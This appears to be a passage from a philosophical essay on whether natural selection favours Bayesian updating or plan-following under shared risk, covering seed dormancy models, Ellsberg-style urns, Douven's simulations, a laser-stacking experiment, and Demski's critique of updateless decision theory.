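Both formulas measure the lineage's growth rate, the first before the signal and the second after it. An act that belongs to the best plan is therefore still best when the signal arrives, so preferences shaped by this kind of selection are dynamically consistent. But the second formula also contains R(ω), which depends on what the plan prescribes after other signals. Because R(ω) is inside the logarithm, it can change which act is best, so evolved preferences can violate consequentialism.

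Hanany and Klibanoff's dynamically consistent rules for ambiguity-averse agents produce updated beliefs that depend on the agent's plan and generally differ from those given by Bayes' rule. Sadowski and Sarver instead use standard Bayesian updating, and the plan matters only because the individual's choices take account of its relatives. They compare this to an externality, an effect that one person's choice has on others.

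The formula only partly updates on the signal, though. It uses conditional probabilities for the individual's private risk, but each shared state keeps its prior weight P(ω), even if the signal is evidence about that state. That evidence enters through P(σ | ω), the fraction of the population that receives the signal in that state. In this respect the calculation resembles an updateless agent's, which also sums results over all states using their prior weights.

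### Drawing from the same urn

Sadowski and Sarver illustrate the theory with a version of Ellsberg's urn. It contains one black ball and two others, each of which is red or yellow, so black is now the colour with a known chance. The two other balls are equally likely to be both red, both yellow, or one of each. Everyone in the population draws independently from an urn with the same contents. A winning bet yields 1 offspring and a losing one yields none.

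If everyone bets on black, a third of them win whatever the urn contains, and the growth factor is 1/3. If everyone bets on red, the winning fraction is 2/3, 1/3 or 0, so the line eventually dies out. A bet that wins on red or yellow has a growth factor of 2/3, and one that wins on black or yellow has one of 0.606. Selection therefore favours the choices that Ellsberg described, black over red and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow, even though the model assigns a definite probability to each possible urn. (All these growth factors are below 1, but multiplying every payoff by the same number would change this without affecting the ranking.)

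Now each individual learns whether its own ball is yellow. Those whose ball isn't yellow choose between red and black. The table gives the fraction of the whole population that wins in each case.

| Choice if not yellow | Relatives with a yellow ball | Two red | One red, one yellow | Two yellow | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lose | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Red | Lose | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
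| Black | Win | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.606 |
| Red | Win | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

If relatives with a yellow ball lose, black is the better choice. If they win, red is better, because bets on red succeed most often when few relatives have yellow balls. More winners in one group then make up for fewer in the other, so exactly two thirds of the population wins whatever the urn contains.

An individual that has drawn a ball that isn't yellow has the same evidence in all four rows, but its choice depends on what it would have won with a yellow ball. Ellsberg's subjects would have to choose the same way to stay dynamically consistent. In the model, this dependence has a practical purpose because other members of the lineage are drawing yellow balls at the same moment, though in a single person it would seem like a preoccupation with what might have been.

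### Signals that everyone receives, and signals that nobody receives

Suppose that the marks on the seeds belong to years. In one year out of three, chosen at random, every seed carries A, and in the other years every seed carries B. The policy that was best before, with all A-seeds germinating and all B-seeds dormant, now destroys the line in the first dry year with A-seeds. Sadowski and Sarver call signals of this kind public and give the growth rate for them. If r(ω, σ) is the average number of offspring in state ω when everyone has received σ, their formula amounts to

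Σ_σ P(σ) × Σ_ω P(ω | σ) × ln r(ω, σ).

This sum has a separate term for each signal, just as Ada's has one for each forecast. A lineage does best by using the conditional probabilities to choose separately for each signal, so a third of the seeds should germinate every year, whatever their mark. The best act after B no longer depends on what seeds do after A, even though the risk is still shared and the criterion is still logarithmic. Shared risk can therefore produce that dependence only if relatives receive different signals in the same generation.

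Sadowski and Sarver make a closely related point about laboratory tests of their theory. In a 2012 experiment with an urn like Ellsberg's, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort redrew the ball until it had one of the two colours they wanted to ask about. In the terms of the example, nobody ever learned that their ball was yellow. For this design, the model predicts a bet on black regardless of what the plan prescribes for yellow, and the same choice before and after the signal. A test of its more surprising prediction would have to include people who draw yellow.

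Individuals can also violate consequentialism without shared risk if they adapt in ways that an observer doesn't see, such as changing their physique or buying equipment. An individual can adapt better when it knows what is coming, so selection can favour a preference for certainty. Sadowski and Sarver prove that, for suitable sets of possible adaptations, the resulting preferences take the form of rank-dependent utility, the family that includes Buchak's theory. These preferences satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism if individuals adapt after the signal. If individuals must adapt before it, they are still dynamically consistent in the sense that they never depart from the best plan, but they can violate consequentialism because their adaptation suits the plan as a whole.

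The cautious Ada refused a free forecast because she squared the probabilities of everything that might happen, including which forecast she would hear. If she had evolved to adapt after the signal, she would square only the probabilities she has after hearing the forecast, and take an ordinary average over the forecasts. Listening would then be worth 0.43 × 7 + 0.57 × 8.0, or about 7.57, compared with 7 for not listening, so she would have no reason to refuse.

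### Offspring relative to the population

Alan Grafen in 1999 and Philip Curry in 2001 showed that expected-utility maximization can still hold under shared risk if one measures an individual's success relative to the population average. Okasha explains that an individual that leaves n offspring in state ω has a relative output of n / r̄(ω), where r̄(ω) is the population's average number of offspring per individual in that state, and that selection favours the highest expected relative output.

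If a third of the seeds in a population germinate, the average output per seed is 2 in a wet year and 2/3 in a dry one. Relative to that average, a germinating seed's output is 4/2 = 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while a dormant seed's is 1/2 in a wet year and 3/2 in a dry one. Both have an expected relative output of 1. If half the seeds germinated, the expected values would be 0.8 for germinating and 1.2 for staying dormant, so dormancy would spread. If none germinated, the expected values would be 2 for germinating and 1 for staying dormant, so germination would spread.

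McNamara had found an equivalent description that keeps absolute numbers of offspring but distorts the probabilities. One divides each state's probability by r̄(ω) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the population where a third of the seeds germinate, this gives wet years a weight of 1/4 and dry years a weight of 3/4, so each seed behaves as if dry years were more likely than they are.

Measuring relative output also restores the case for conditionalization. In an example from the supplement to Sadowski and Sarver, an urn is equally likely to hold only red or only yellow balls. Each individual bets on a colour and leaves 1 offspring if right and none if wrong. If the urn is yellow, everyone receives the same weak signal. If it is red, each individual independently receives either the weak signal, with probability 4/5, or a decisive signal that never occurs with a yellow urn, with probability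 1/5. The best plan is to bet on red after the decisive signal. After the weak signal, 3/8 of the recipients should bet on red and 5/8 on yellow.

An individual that conditionalizes on the weak signal has a credence of 5/9 in yellow. If it maximized its own expected offspring, it would always bet on yellow, and so would everyone else who received that signal. But under the best plan, the average number of offspring is 0.5 if the urn is red and 0.625 if it is yellow. The individual's expected output relative to that average is therefore (4/9) / 0.5 for a bet on red and (5/9) / 0.625 for a bet on yellow. Both are about 0.89, so nobody gains relative output by departing from the plan, and the updating rule does not need to be distorted.

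Okasha argues that Curry's result doesn't contradict Robson's, because the two describe outcomes differently. The fittest choices violate expected utility theory if an outcome is a number of offspring, but satisfy it if an outcome is that number relative to the population average. Describing outcomes relative to the average also removes the violation of consequentialism. Once r̄(ω) is known, the comparison between a B-seed's acts doesn't depend on what that seed would have done with mark A. What the A-seeds do affects r̄(ω), but this is a fact about the actual population.

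Even under this redescription, the lineage needs a randomizing mechanism to produce the right proportions. When a population follows a best plan that divides individuals with the same signal between two acts, those acts have equal expected relative output. An individual that maximizes this quantity is then indifferent between the acts, so maximizing it does not ensure that three in eight individuals bet on red.

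Okasha also doubts that organisms could use relative output as a guide. An animal would have to know how many offspring the rest of the population will leave in each state, which is probably impossible for most species. He says evolution has made people care about their relatives, which can make cooperation rational where a selfish person would refuse it, but keeping track of an entire population is much harder. He thinks evolution may do no better than produce creatures that care about their absolute number of offspring or about things that promote it, such as food and sex. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* he treats this as an empirical claim, which would be false if animals responded differently to shared and independent risks.

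Heller and Nehama likewise doubt that people in prehistoric times knew what everyone else was choosing, and they propose a mechanism that doesn't require this knowledge. The most risk-tolerant people value a gamble at its ordinary average, and the least tolerant value it at its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), which is much lower. The rest fall in between, so the better the gamble, the larger the proportion of people who take it. In their simulations, a simple distribution of attitudes to risk came within about 0.15 per cent of the best possible growth.

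Okasha's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that individuals calculate their relative output than to the idea that the fittest policy could evolve. Selection can establish a plant line in which a third of the seeds germinate, even if no seed responds to the rest of the population. Such a line does well only while the weather is similar to the weather it evolved in, whereas an individual that could calculate its relative output could adjust.

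### Occupied and merely possible branches

The seeds seem to be an evolutionary example of updateless choice. The best policy is the one with the highest growth rate under the prior, and each seed follows that policy for its mark, even when another act would give it more expected offspring. The risk of mixing up the two best policies also resembles the flaw that Dai corrected in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy at once.

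However, a B-seed can make the right choice without ignoring its evidence. If it could reason and cared about its lineage, it could conditionalize on its mark, observe that the A-seeds are germinating, and conclude that the lineage needs some dormant seeds. The A-seeds are living relatives that carry out the rest of the plan, and they will leave actual offspring if the year is wet. Sadowski and Sarver describe the individual's choice as a best response to what the others are doing.

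In counterfactual mugging, Ada has no such relatives. The coin has landed tails, and nobody receives the $10,000. Sadowski and Sarver don't discuss this case, but we can add a predictor to an evolutionary model. Suppose that each animal normally leaves 2 offspring. An infallible predictor tosses a separate coin for each animal. On tails it asks the animal to give up 1 of its offspring, and on heads it adds 4 if the animal would have given one up on tails. Animals that would give one up average 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 offspring, while those that would refuse average 2, so the willingness to give one up spreads. An animal that does so on tails has one fewer offspring, but about half of the willing animals in its generation get the 4 extra offspring.

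If the predictor instead tosses one coin per generation for the whole population, payers multiply by 6 or by 1 each generation. Their long-run growth factor is √6, or about 2.45, so they still outgrow the refusers. When the coin lands tails, no living relative of a payer gains anything, but relatives in other generations do. If paying meant losing both offspring, the first tails would wipe out the payers, whereas with separate coins they would average 3 offspring and still spread.

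Suppose that the predictor appears once in the history of the population, with a single coin for everyone, and the coin lands tails. Payers leave 1 offspring each and refusers leave 2, so the ratio of payers to refusers halves, and no other generation makes up for the loss. Before the toss, paying had both higher expected offspring and higher expected log growth. But selection acts only on actual offspring, so the extra offspring that payers would have had after heads don't affect the ratio.

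A defender of updateless choice could reply that no lineage evolves a separate response to every situation. Its members may meet many different predictors, each with an independent coin. About half of these coins land heads, so a general disposition to keep to the best policy could spread even though they meet each predictor only once. This is a reasonable account of how the disposition might evolve, if the predictors are common and can tell who has it. Ada might have inherited it, and so might pay.

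Her ancestors, though, collected real rewards. When a payer among them lost on tails, others with the same disposition were winning, had won, or would win later. Nesov's stipulations rule out any such winnings for Ada. If she cares only about what her payment achieves in the world as she now knows it, her ancestors' success explains why she is inclined to pay but gives her no reason to pay. To have a reason, she would need to give weight to the winnings of a self who doesn't exist. A B-seed that cared about its lineage would similarly give weight to the offspring of A-seeds, although those A-seeds do exist.

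## Simulations, experiments and field observations

The seeds that conditionalized on their marks died out because they ignored a risk they all shared. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, describes computer simulations in which agents that conditionalize also die out, although each faces its own risks. He thinks we should judge a rule for revising beliefs by how well it serves a particular goal in a particular environment. Even if a bookmaker can exploit people who don't conditionalize, he argues, they may get something in return for the money they lose, as people do when they pay to dine out. He thinks other rules can offer speed in return.

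### Guessing the bias of a coin

In the simpler simulation, someone repeatedly tosses a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or any other multiple of 0.1 up to 1. Each agent starts with a credence of 1/11 in each of these hypotheses and revises its credences after every toss. One agent conditionalizes. The other follows a rule that Bas van Fraassen discussed in 1989 as a way of giving extra weight to the best explanation. On seeing a result E, its new credence in hypothesis H_i is

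(P(H_i) × P(E | H_i) + b_i) / Σ_j (P(H_j) × P(E | H_j) + b_j).

The bonus b_i is 0.05 for the hypothesis closest to the share of heads so far and zero for the rest. Hypotheses that tie for closest split the 0.05. If every bonus were zero, the rule would be conditionalization. If the first toss lands heads, the conditionalizing agent's credence that the coin always lands heads rises from 0.09 to 0.18, while the other agent's rises to 0.26.

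Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each possible chance of heads. He recorded when each agent's credence in the true hypothesis first passed 0.9, and when it passed 0.9 for good. By both measures the agent with the bonus was faster. It most often got there around the hundredth toss, and the Bayesian usually took considerably longer. For chances between 0.1 and 0.5, the difference was statistically significant in every case except 0.1. (Higher chances give mirror images of these results.)

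He measured accuracy by the squared error, summed over the eleven hypotheses and averaged over the tosses. For most chances of heads the Bayesian was more accurate, but never by a statistically significant margin. The bonus causes errors because it often goes to the wrong hypothesis. After the first ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the bonus goes to a false hypothesis unless exactly five tosses landed heads, which happens only about one time in four.

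Douven warns against concluding from this that the bonus is better, since the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the agent needs its beliefs for. A Bayesian could also point out that, by the accuracy arguments, conditionalizing must have the lowest expected squared error when averaged over the eleven equally likely hypotheses, so the tests only failed to detect a small difference. And an agent that needs to act sooner can still conditionalize and act at a credence of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

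### Doctors who must act in time

That last point matters more in Douven's main simulation, where the agents act on their beliefs. They are doctors in an intensive care unit who have to work out what is wrong with each patient. There are again eleven equally likely possibilities, and one test result arrives per unit of time, so the statistical problem is the same as with the coin. Meanwhile, the patient's risk of death rises. A doctor intervenes as soon as her credence in one of the possibilities passes 0.9. The right intervention lowers the risk, and a wrong one raises it.

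The simulation starts with 200 doctors. Fifty conditionalize and fifty give a bonus to the best explanation. The other hundred use one of two related rules, based on measures of explanatory power that Karl Popper and I. J. Good proposed. These rules give a hypothesis extra weight if it made the evidence more probable than the doctor had expected, and reduce its weight if it made the evidence less probable. Each doctor who doesn't conditionalize starts with a random setting between 0 and 0.25 for how strongly explanation counts. Every doctor treats 100 patients. The half whose patients have the best average survival then go on to the next generation, each with an exact copy. Douven ran the simulation 100 times, for 100 generations each time.

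No Bayesians were left in the last generation of any run. By then, the simple bonus was the most common rule, well ahead of Popper's.

| Rule | Average setting in the last generation | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the best explanation | 0.010 | 0.873 |
| Popper's measure | 0.227 | 0.872 |
| Good's measure | 0.117 | 0.871 |

The differences between the survivors are small. Per 10,000 patients, doctors using the bonus would save 14 more than those using Popper's measure and 24 more than those using Good's. The bonus doctors also nearly went extinct early on, because their settings started at an average of 0.125, more than ten times the value that worked best. When Douven used a different type of curve for the rising risk of death, Popper's measure did best and the Bayesians again disappeared. He had expected some conditions to favour them, but found none in the many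 variations he tried.

A Bayesian can accept all of these results and attribute them to the confidence threshold for intervening, since the bonus helps by getting a doctor past it sooner. Suppose a doctor is 80 per cent confident of her diagnosis and the patient's risk of death is 0.2. The right intervention would halve the risk, and a wrong one would raise it halfway to 1, which here means 0.6. If she intervenes now, the patient survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If she waits until she is 90 per cent confident and the risk has grown to 0.5, the probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A doctor who conditionalized and maximized expected survival would intervene now, but Douven's Bayesians have to wait until they reach the threshold.

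Okasha's proof applies if waiting counts as an available act. The patients' risks are independent and the doctors' prior matches the way the computer assigns conditions, so no pairing of an updating rule with a choice rule could save more patients on average than conditionalizing and maximizing expected survival. Douven's simulation doesn't include that pairing.

He defends the threshold in two ways. Studies find that physicians decide in roughly this way, and the long-term side effects of treatment might make 90 per cent the right threshold. But the doctors' score counts only survival. If side effects justify waiting for better evidence, the score should also count them against a doctor whose bonus made her confident on weaker evidence.

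The contest was also uneven because the doctors using the other rules varied, while the fifty Bayesians were all alike. Douven considers the main advantage of the other rules to be a setting that can be adjusted to the circumstances. In his simulation, selection adjusted it by choosing among doctors who started with different settings. Selection could have adjusted the Bayesians too if they had inherited different thresholds.

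Despite this criticism, Douven's results show, as the marked seeds did, that an agent that can't change how it chooses may do better if it doesn't conditionalize. Real doctors may well be stuck with fixed thresholds. Douven argues against the claim that everyone should conditionalize in every context, and his results are a problem for anyone who makes that claim without mentioning how the agent chooses. They are weaker evidence against the claim that selection produces updaters, because all his doctors revise their opinions after every test and differ only in how much. The results have no bearing on updateless choice, because what happens to a patient never depends on what the doctor would have done after different test results.

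### How people revise their opinions

Douven chose his rules partly because people seem to follow something like them. In an experiment that he and Jonah Schupbach published in 2015, participants saw two urns, urn A with 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter picked an urn by tossing a fair coin, out of the participants' sight, and drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how likely it was that the balls came from urn A. If the first ball was black, a Bayesian would give urn A a probability of 2/3.

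The correct probabilities and the participants' ratings of the two explanations together predicted their answers much better than the correct probabilities alone. This counts against the view that people conditionalize, because the experiment fixed both the prior and the chance of each colour, so participants had no good reason to give extra weight to the better explanation. It doesn't show that the ratings influenced the answers, because someone who already feels sure of urn A may rate it as the better explanation for that reason.

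In a second analysis of the same data, Douven and Schupbach replaced the ratings with values calculated from formulas such as Popper's and Good's, and again predicted the answers better than with the correct probabilities alone. Nobody's feelings could have influenced these values, but the formulas use only the probabilities a Bayesian would use, so the improvement might just mean that people systematically overreact or underreact to evidence.

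Douven reviews other experiments that support the same conclusion. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors were more inclined to convict when they heard the evidence in an order that made it easy to construct a story of the crime. Someone who conditionalizes on the same evidence ends up with the same credence whatever the order. In a 2012 study by Bes and colleagues, participants learned how three variables were correlated and causally related, but based their probability judgments on the causal information alone. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have tried to explain many known departures from the probability calculus by limited memory, but Douven argues that their account doesn't explain the urn experiment.

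It is less clear that these departures harm people. When Douven reanalysed the urn data, he found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to have more accurate credences. One possible reason is that people in such experiments often adjust their credences too little after each draw, which Ward Edwards called conservatism in 1968. Giving extra weight to the better explanation would partly correct this mistake. Coherent credences can also be inaccurate. Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 125 academics about the benefits of prostate cancer screening and found no correlation between how well their answers conformed to Bayesian principles and how accurate they were. The most consistent respondent was also the least accurate.

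Such findings don't count against the evolutionary case for updating, because it doesn't predict exact credences. Okasha's animal can climb the tree when it should and still have a credence that a psychologist would find badly wrong. Experiments in which people state probabilities are therefore a more direct test of whether people conditionalize than of whether they act on the best policy. They also can't settle what people ought to do. If most of Ada's neighbours were swayed by the order in which they heard two forecasts, she would have no reason to imitate them.

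### Foraging animals and dormant seeds

Biologists can study how animals update only through their behaviour. According to *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, there is evidence that animals sometimes combine what they already know with new information in a roughly Bayesian way. Okasha cites T. J. Valone's 2006 article "Are animals capable of Bayesian updating?" and interprets the claim as being only about behaviour.

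Behaviour that fits Bayesian updating can also come from a fixed habit. Suppose one patch in three is good, and a bird finds food on half its probes in a good patch but only one in ten in a bad patch. If it finds nothing, its credence that the patch is good should fall from 0.33 to 0.22 after one probe, 0.13 after two and 0.08 after three. A Bayesian bird that gave up below 0.1 would therefore leave after three empty probes. A bird with an inborn habit of leaving after three empty probes would do the same, and we couldn't tell the two apart however long we watched them in this habitat.

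An experimenter could distinguish the Bayesian bird from the bird with the fixed habit by making two patches in three good. Once the Bayesian bird had learned of the change, it would leave after five empty probes, when its credence that the patch was good would first drop below 0.1. The bird with the fixed habit would still leave after three. But a bird might learn by trial and error that staying longer gets it more food, without representing how common good patches are. Each such test therefore rules out some simple habits but not more flexible ones.

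Selection can also make learning unnecessary. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare two options. The better one yields 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1, and the worse one has these probabilities reversed. An animal that tries each option once and then sticks with whichever did better, choosing at random after a tie, ends up with the better option only two-thirds of the time, whereas an animal born preferring that option always chooses it. In their view, selection leaves decisions to the individual's own observations where local conditions are too new or too changeable for inherited preferences to fit them. If they are right, much well-adapted behaviour will reflect evidence encountered by an animal's ancestors rather than by the animal itself.

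Ecologists can use plants to test whether lineages follow policies that suit a shared risk. The plant lineage that faced wet and dry years equally often grew fastest when a third of its seeds germinated. Suppose a second species has the same average of 2 offspring per germinating seed, but with less variation. Its seeds leave 2.5 offspring in wet years and none in dry ones, and four years in five are wet. This species would grow fastest if two thirds of its seeds germinated. Ecologists can therefore compare species in the field and check whether those with more variable success keep a larger share of their seeds in the ground. This pattern would support the growth-rate criterion, though it could have other causes, such as the benefit to seeds of not competing with their siblings. It would not be evidence of updating, since a seed can follow this policy without responding to any signal.

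### One laser for everyone

In 2024, Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino ran a laboratory experiment in which people faced shared and independent risks. This account of it comes from a survey that Robalino wrote with Robson. Each participant stacks up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fires at a random height. The participant earns a fixed sum for every box if the laser misses the stack, and nothing if it hits. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would stack 25 boxes, and more cautious people stack fewer.

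Every participant did this task alone and then in one of three social versions, each with 30 other people.

| Version | What the participant chooses | How the others' luck is related |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The height of everyone's stack | The same laser hits or misses all |
| Positive | Only their own stack, after seeing the others' | The same laser tends to hit or miss all |
| Negative | Only their own stack, which hangs from the ceiling | A shot that misses the others is more likely to hit it |

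For any number of boxes, the participant's own chances are the same in every version, so a person who cared only about their own payoff would always choose the same height. Participants stacked an average of 19.5 boxes when alone. They took significantly less risk in the lead and positive versions, and slightly more in the negative version, though the increase was not statistically significant.

The three versions help rule out two rival explanations. People might be cautious in the lead version because they dislike gambling on behalf of others, but this can't explain their caution in the positive version, where their choice affects nobody else. In the positive version they might instead be copying the stacks they can see, but the extra caution disappears in the negative version, where they can see the stacks too.

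The effect may be very small. Robson and Robalino measure caution with a number that is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and lower for more cautious people. They report an average of 0.738 for people playing alone and a fall of 0.0118 in the lead version, which is about a fifth of a box for a person with the average value. They still describe the fall as similar in size to the difference between men and women.

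Okasha said that this kind of result would count against his guess that organisms care only about their own absolute success, at least if it holds outside the laboratory. It also fits the prediction that selection makes people more averse to shared risk. But the experiment doesn't show where this preference comes from. A person who enjoys winning less when everyone else has won too would behave the same way whether natural selection or growing up with competitive siblings produced that attitude. The theory is also about large populations, and thirty strangers are a tiny part of one. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may apply a rule of thumb that suited larger groups. Sadowski and Sarver consider it an open question whether their model describes such small groups.

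Some of the best plans in that model require individuals with the same evidence to act differently, which they can do by choosing at random. Sadowski and Sarver cite experiments in which people would pay little for an outside device that chose at random between two options for them, or would even pay to avoid it. They read this as a possible sign that people prefer to do the randomizing themselves. People who saw no point in randomizing would also pay little, so the evidence is slight.

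Nobody in the laser experiment receives evidence between planning and choosing, so it tests the attitude to risk from which Sadowski and Sarver derive plan-following, but not plan-following itself. The urn experiment by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort doesn't test plan-following either, because nobody in it could learn that their ball was yellow. A better experiment would let some people draw yellow and test whether the rest choose according to what those people stand to win. Even if they did, the winnings would go to other people in the room, whereas Ada is the only person Nesov's predictor asks to pay. To find out whether people pay in her position, an experimenter would need a convincing way to predict them.

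## Where an updateless agent's prior comes from, and whether it can learn

In Nesov's problem, the coin is fair by stipulation, and Ada knows that the predictor is honest and reliable. Her prior is therefore just the problem description written as probabilities. Someone who met such a predictor in real life would first have to learn these facts, perhaps from a long public record of correct predictions. In 2024 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued that UDT has trouble learning such facts.

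He thinks we can say that a UDT agent pays only if it has lived long enough to learn a fair amount about the world, has strong evidence that it is facing this problem, and has nothing else in its prior that gives it a reason to refuse. The last condition is hard to guarantee. Conditionalizing never raises a probability of zero, so an agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. Ray Solomonoff's prior, for example, gives some weight to every computable world and more to those with short descriptions. A prior that broad includes some very strange worlds.

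### The same coin every week

In one of Demski's cases, Ada pays the $100, and the predictor returns a week later and asks for another $100. It explains that it is still using the original coin flip and will return every week forever. Had the coin landed heads, it would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid on tails. Suppose she can afford the payments, values every dollar equally, and discounts the distant future just enough to keep the totals finite.

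Each week's payment has the same expected gain under her prior as the first, $4,950, so if UDT requires the first payment, it requires every later one too. After ten years she has paid $52,000 and received nothing, though under her prior she had an even chance of receiving $5.2 million.

Demski expects many readers to feel uneasy long before then, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. One reader said they would keep paying in the coin case but lean towards never paying in the pi case, because a world with a different digit would contradict other things they know.

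The case is a weaker argument against UDT than it first looks. Ada learns nothing relevant after the first week, since she knew from the start that the coin had landed tails. Another reader compared the case to a single visit in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment, which is how UDT treats it. Anyone who would pay once on those terms has no new reason to stop. Demski later accepted that the case mainly persuades people who already agree with him. It does show vividly that Ada's winnings never arrive. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, she could expect to be about $2.57 million richer after ten years, but with only one coin, no later week makes up for the first payment.

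### Lizard World

In his other case, which concerns evidence, Ada's prior gives probability 1/2 to living on Earth, where she will face the ordinary mugging once, and 1/2 to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they give a reward R to anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. That policy includes refusing to pay on Earth.

| Policy | Earth (1/2) | Lizard World (1/2) | Expected gain |
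|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Earth | $4,950 | 0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse on Earth | 0 | R | R/2 |

A UDT agent refuses if R is above $4,950. The arithmetic is like that of No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who refuse, but Demski focuses on what Ada knows when she chooses. Even if she has lived on Earth for forty years and is as certain of that as anyone can be, UDT still gives the lizards a weight of one half.

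Under a broad prior the lizards would have far less than half the weight, but so would the mugging. Let m be the prior probability of all the histories in which Ada plays the predictor's game, and q that of Lizard World. Paying then has a total expected gain of

m × 4,950 − q × R.

If m is one in a million and q is one in a thousand, any reward above $4.95 makes her refuse. If nothing in any other world depends on what she does, the second term is zero and she pays however small m is. UDT can therefore learn in ordinary problems, as Dai's agent did with the urn. It has difficulty when what happens in another world in its prior depends on what it does here.

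A reader objected that opposing worlds may cancel out, as defenders of paying had argued about No-mega. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case. He still thinks such an agent's actions will often depend more on worlds it knows it isn't in than on what it knows about its own, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this. With the numbers above, Ada would pay only if opposing worlds cancelled out almost exactly, and a broad prior doesn't guarantee that.

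Another reader pointed out that updating agents can have absurd priors too. Someone might give a high probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so eat none. Demski replied that an updating agent can correct such a prior by learning. If Ada starts with a credence of 1/2 in the god, and her experience is a thousand times more probable without him than with him, her credence falls to about 0.001. Equally strong evidence against the lizards would not change their weight in UDT's calculation. But learning does not help with a god who leaves no trace, since every observation is equally probable with or without him. In that case, both kinds of agent have to rely on having started with a low enough prior.

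### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and Pₙ the probabilities it would have after conditionalizing on its first n observations.

- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are ones that UDT would make with Pₙ as the prior.
- Eventual Learning: at time t, the agent decides as UDT would with P_f(t) as the prior, where f(t) is a number of observations that grows without limit.

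An agent with f(t) = t has updated on all its observations by the time it chooses. Demski wants f to grow more slowly. Suppose Ada makes one observation a week and always chooses using the beliefs she had a year earlier, so that f(t) = t − 52. If the predictor keeps using the same coin toss, she pays for a year, losing $5,200, and then stops, because her year-old beliefs now include the result. If it tosses a new coin every week, she keeps paying, because her year-old beliefs never include the latest result. She also stops taking the lizards into account a year after she has evidence that rules them out.

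Judged by her original prior, stopping is a mistake. Ignoring the discount, paying for one year and then refusing has an expected gain over ten years of 0.5 × (520,000 − 5,200) = $257,400, compared with about $2.57 million for paying throughout.

In the repeated mugging, Learning-UDT requires Ada's decisions to eventually agree both with P₀, which favours paying, and with her probabilities after learning that the coin landed tails, which favour refusing. No agent can do both if it faces an endless mugging and its prior gives that prospect enough weight. The condition therefore restricts the prior as well as the agent, by requiring that what happens in one possible world eventually stops depending on what the agent does in another. If the predictor were certain to retire after five years, Ada could pay until then and still satisfy the condition.

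Demski doesn't know whether a prior can meet this restriction and still be broad enough for an agent to learn that it faces problems like counterfactual mugging. He compares the restriction to learning theory's assumption that the environment contains no fatal traps. Without that assumption, exploring may be irrational. He uses Eventual Learning to show that an agent using UDT can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, but he doesn't insist on it as a norm of rationality.

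### Whether an agent must trust its prior

Demski argues with an imaginary critic who defends UDT. The critic says that UDT sacrifices something in the actual branch only when it gains more in other branches, so requiring the agent to learn means requiring it to eventually ignore that gain. The critic adds that an agent that updates will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. If we restrict the prior instead, the critic says, we must explain why we should expect reality to fit the restriction, or else we are recommending delusion.

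Demski answers the point about rewriting by saying that nobody has proved the conjecture that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged. UDT1.1 always ranks its own policy highest by its prior, but rewriting its program is a separate act that other agents might react to. An agent with a broad and ignorant prior might also rewrite itself by mistake. One reader thinks the conjecture is probably false. If a person decides today how a machine will behave in a thousand years, that choice correlates mostly with other people's choices, whereas a choice the machine made at that time would correlate mostly with those of other advanced machines. The person may therefore not want the machine to choose on the basis of its correlations. Demski agrees that any proof would have to exclude this case by assuming that the environment responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.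 He considers that assumption reasonable when testing whether a theory is sane.

This answer weakens the critic's argument but doesn't reverse it. An updating Ada still has a reason to bind herself before the toss, whether or not UDT is perfectly stable.

The critic also holds that an agent must trust its own prior, which it considers the most accurate description of reality it can give. This resembles the result that, under a proper scoring rule, an agent with coherent credences expects no others to score better. Demski replies that the result covers only alternatives the agent can write out in full. Ada can think that the forecasters' credence in rain is better than hers without knowing what it is, and she can think the same of the credence she will have next year. The critic answers that when Ada learns the better credence, she will treat it as an ordinary observation and adopt it, so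 she needs no separate way of revising her prior.

Demski then appeals to limited computation. To plan for everything she might come to believe, Ada would have to represent all her possible future states of mind inside her present one, though the future ones may be larger and more detailed. Adopting the new beliefs can take much less work than evaluating in advance every policy for responding to them. But he doesn't want to rely on this argument, because it leaves UDT as the ideal that limited agents should approximate.

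Demski's main argument starts with a thought experiment about designing an AI. Suppose we know exactly what people value and can build a working UDT agent, but still need to choose its prior. The critic would give it our own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice things for worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse trades that we would endorse. But we can't write our prior down. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and the machine will be able to discover which is ours. A UDT agent that gave each candidate a weight of one half might follow a policy that is catastrophic by the standard of the right one, even after discovering which one that is. The critic agrees that the machine should update on which prior is ours. Demski then points out that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

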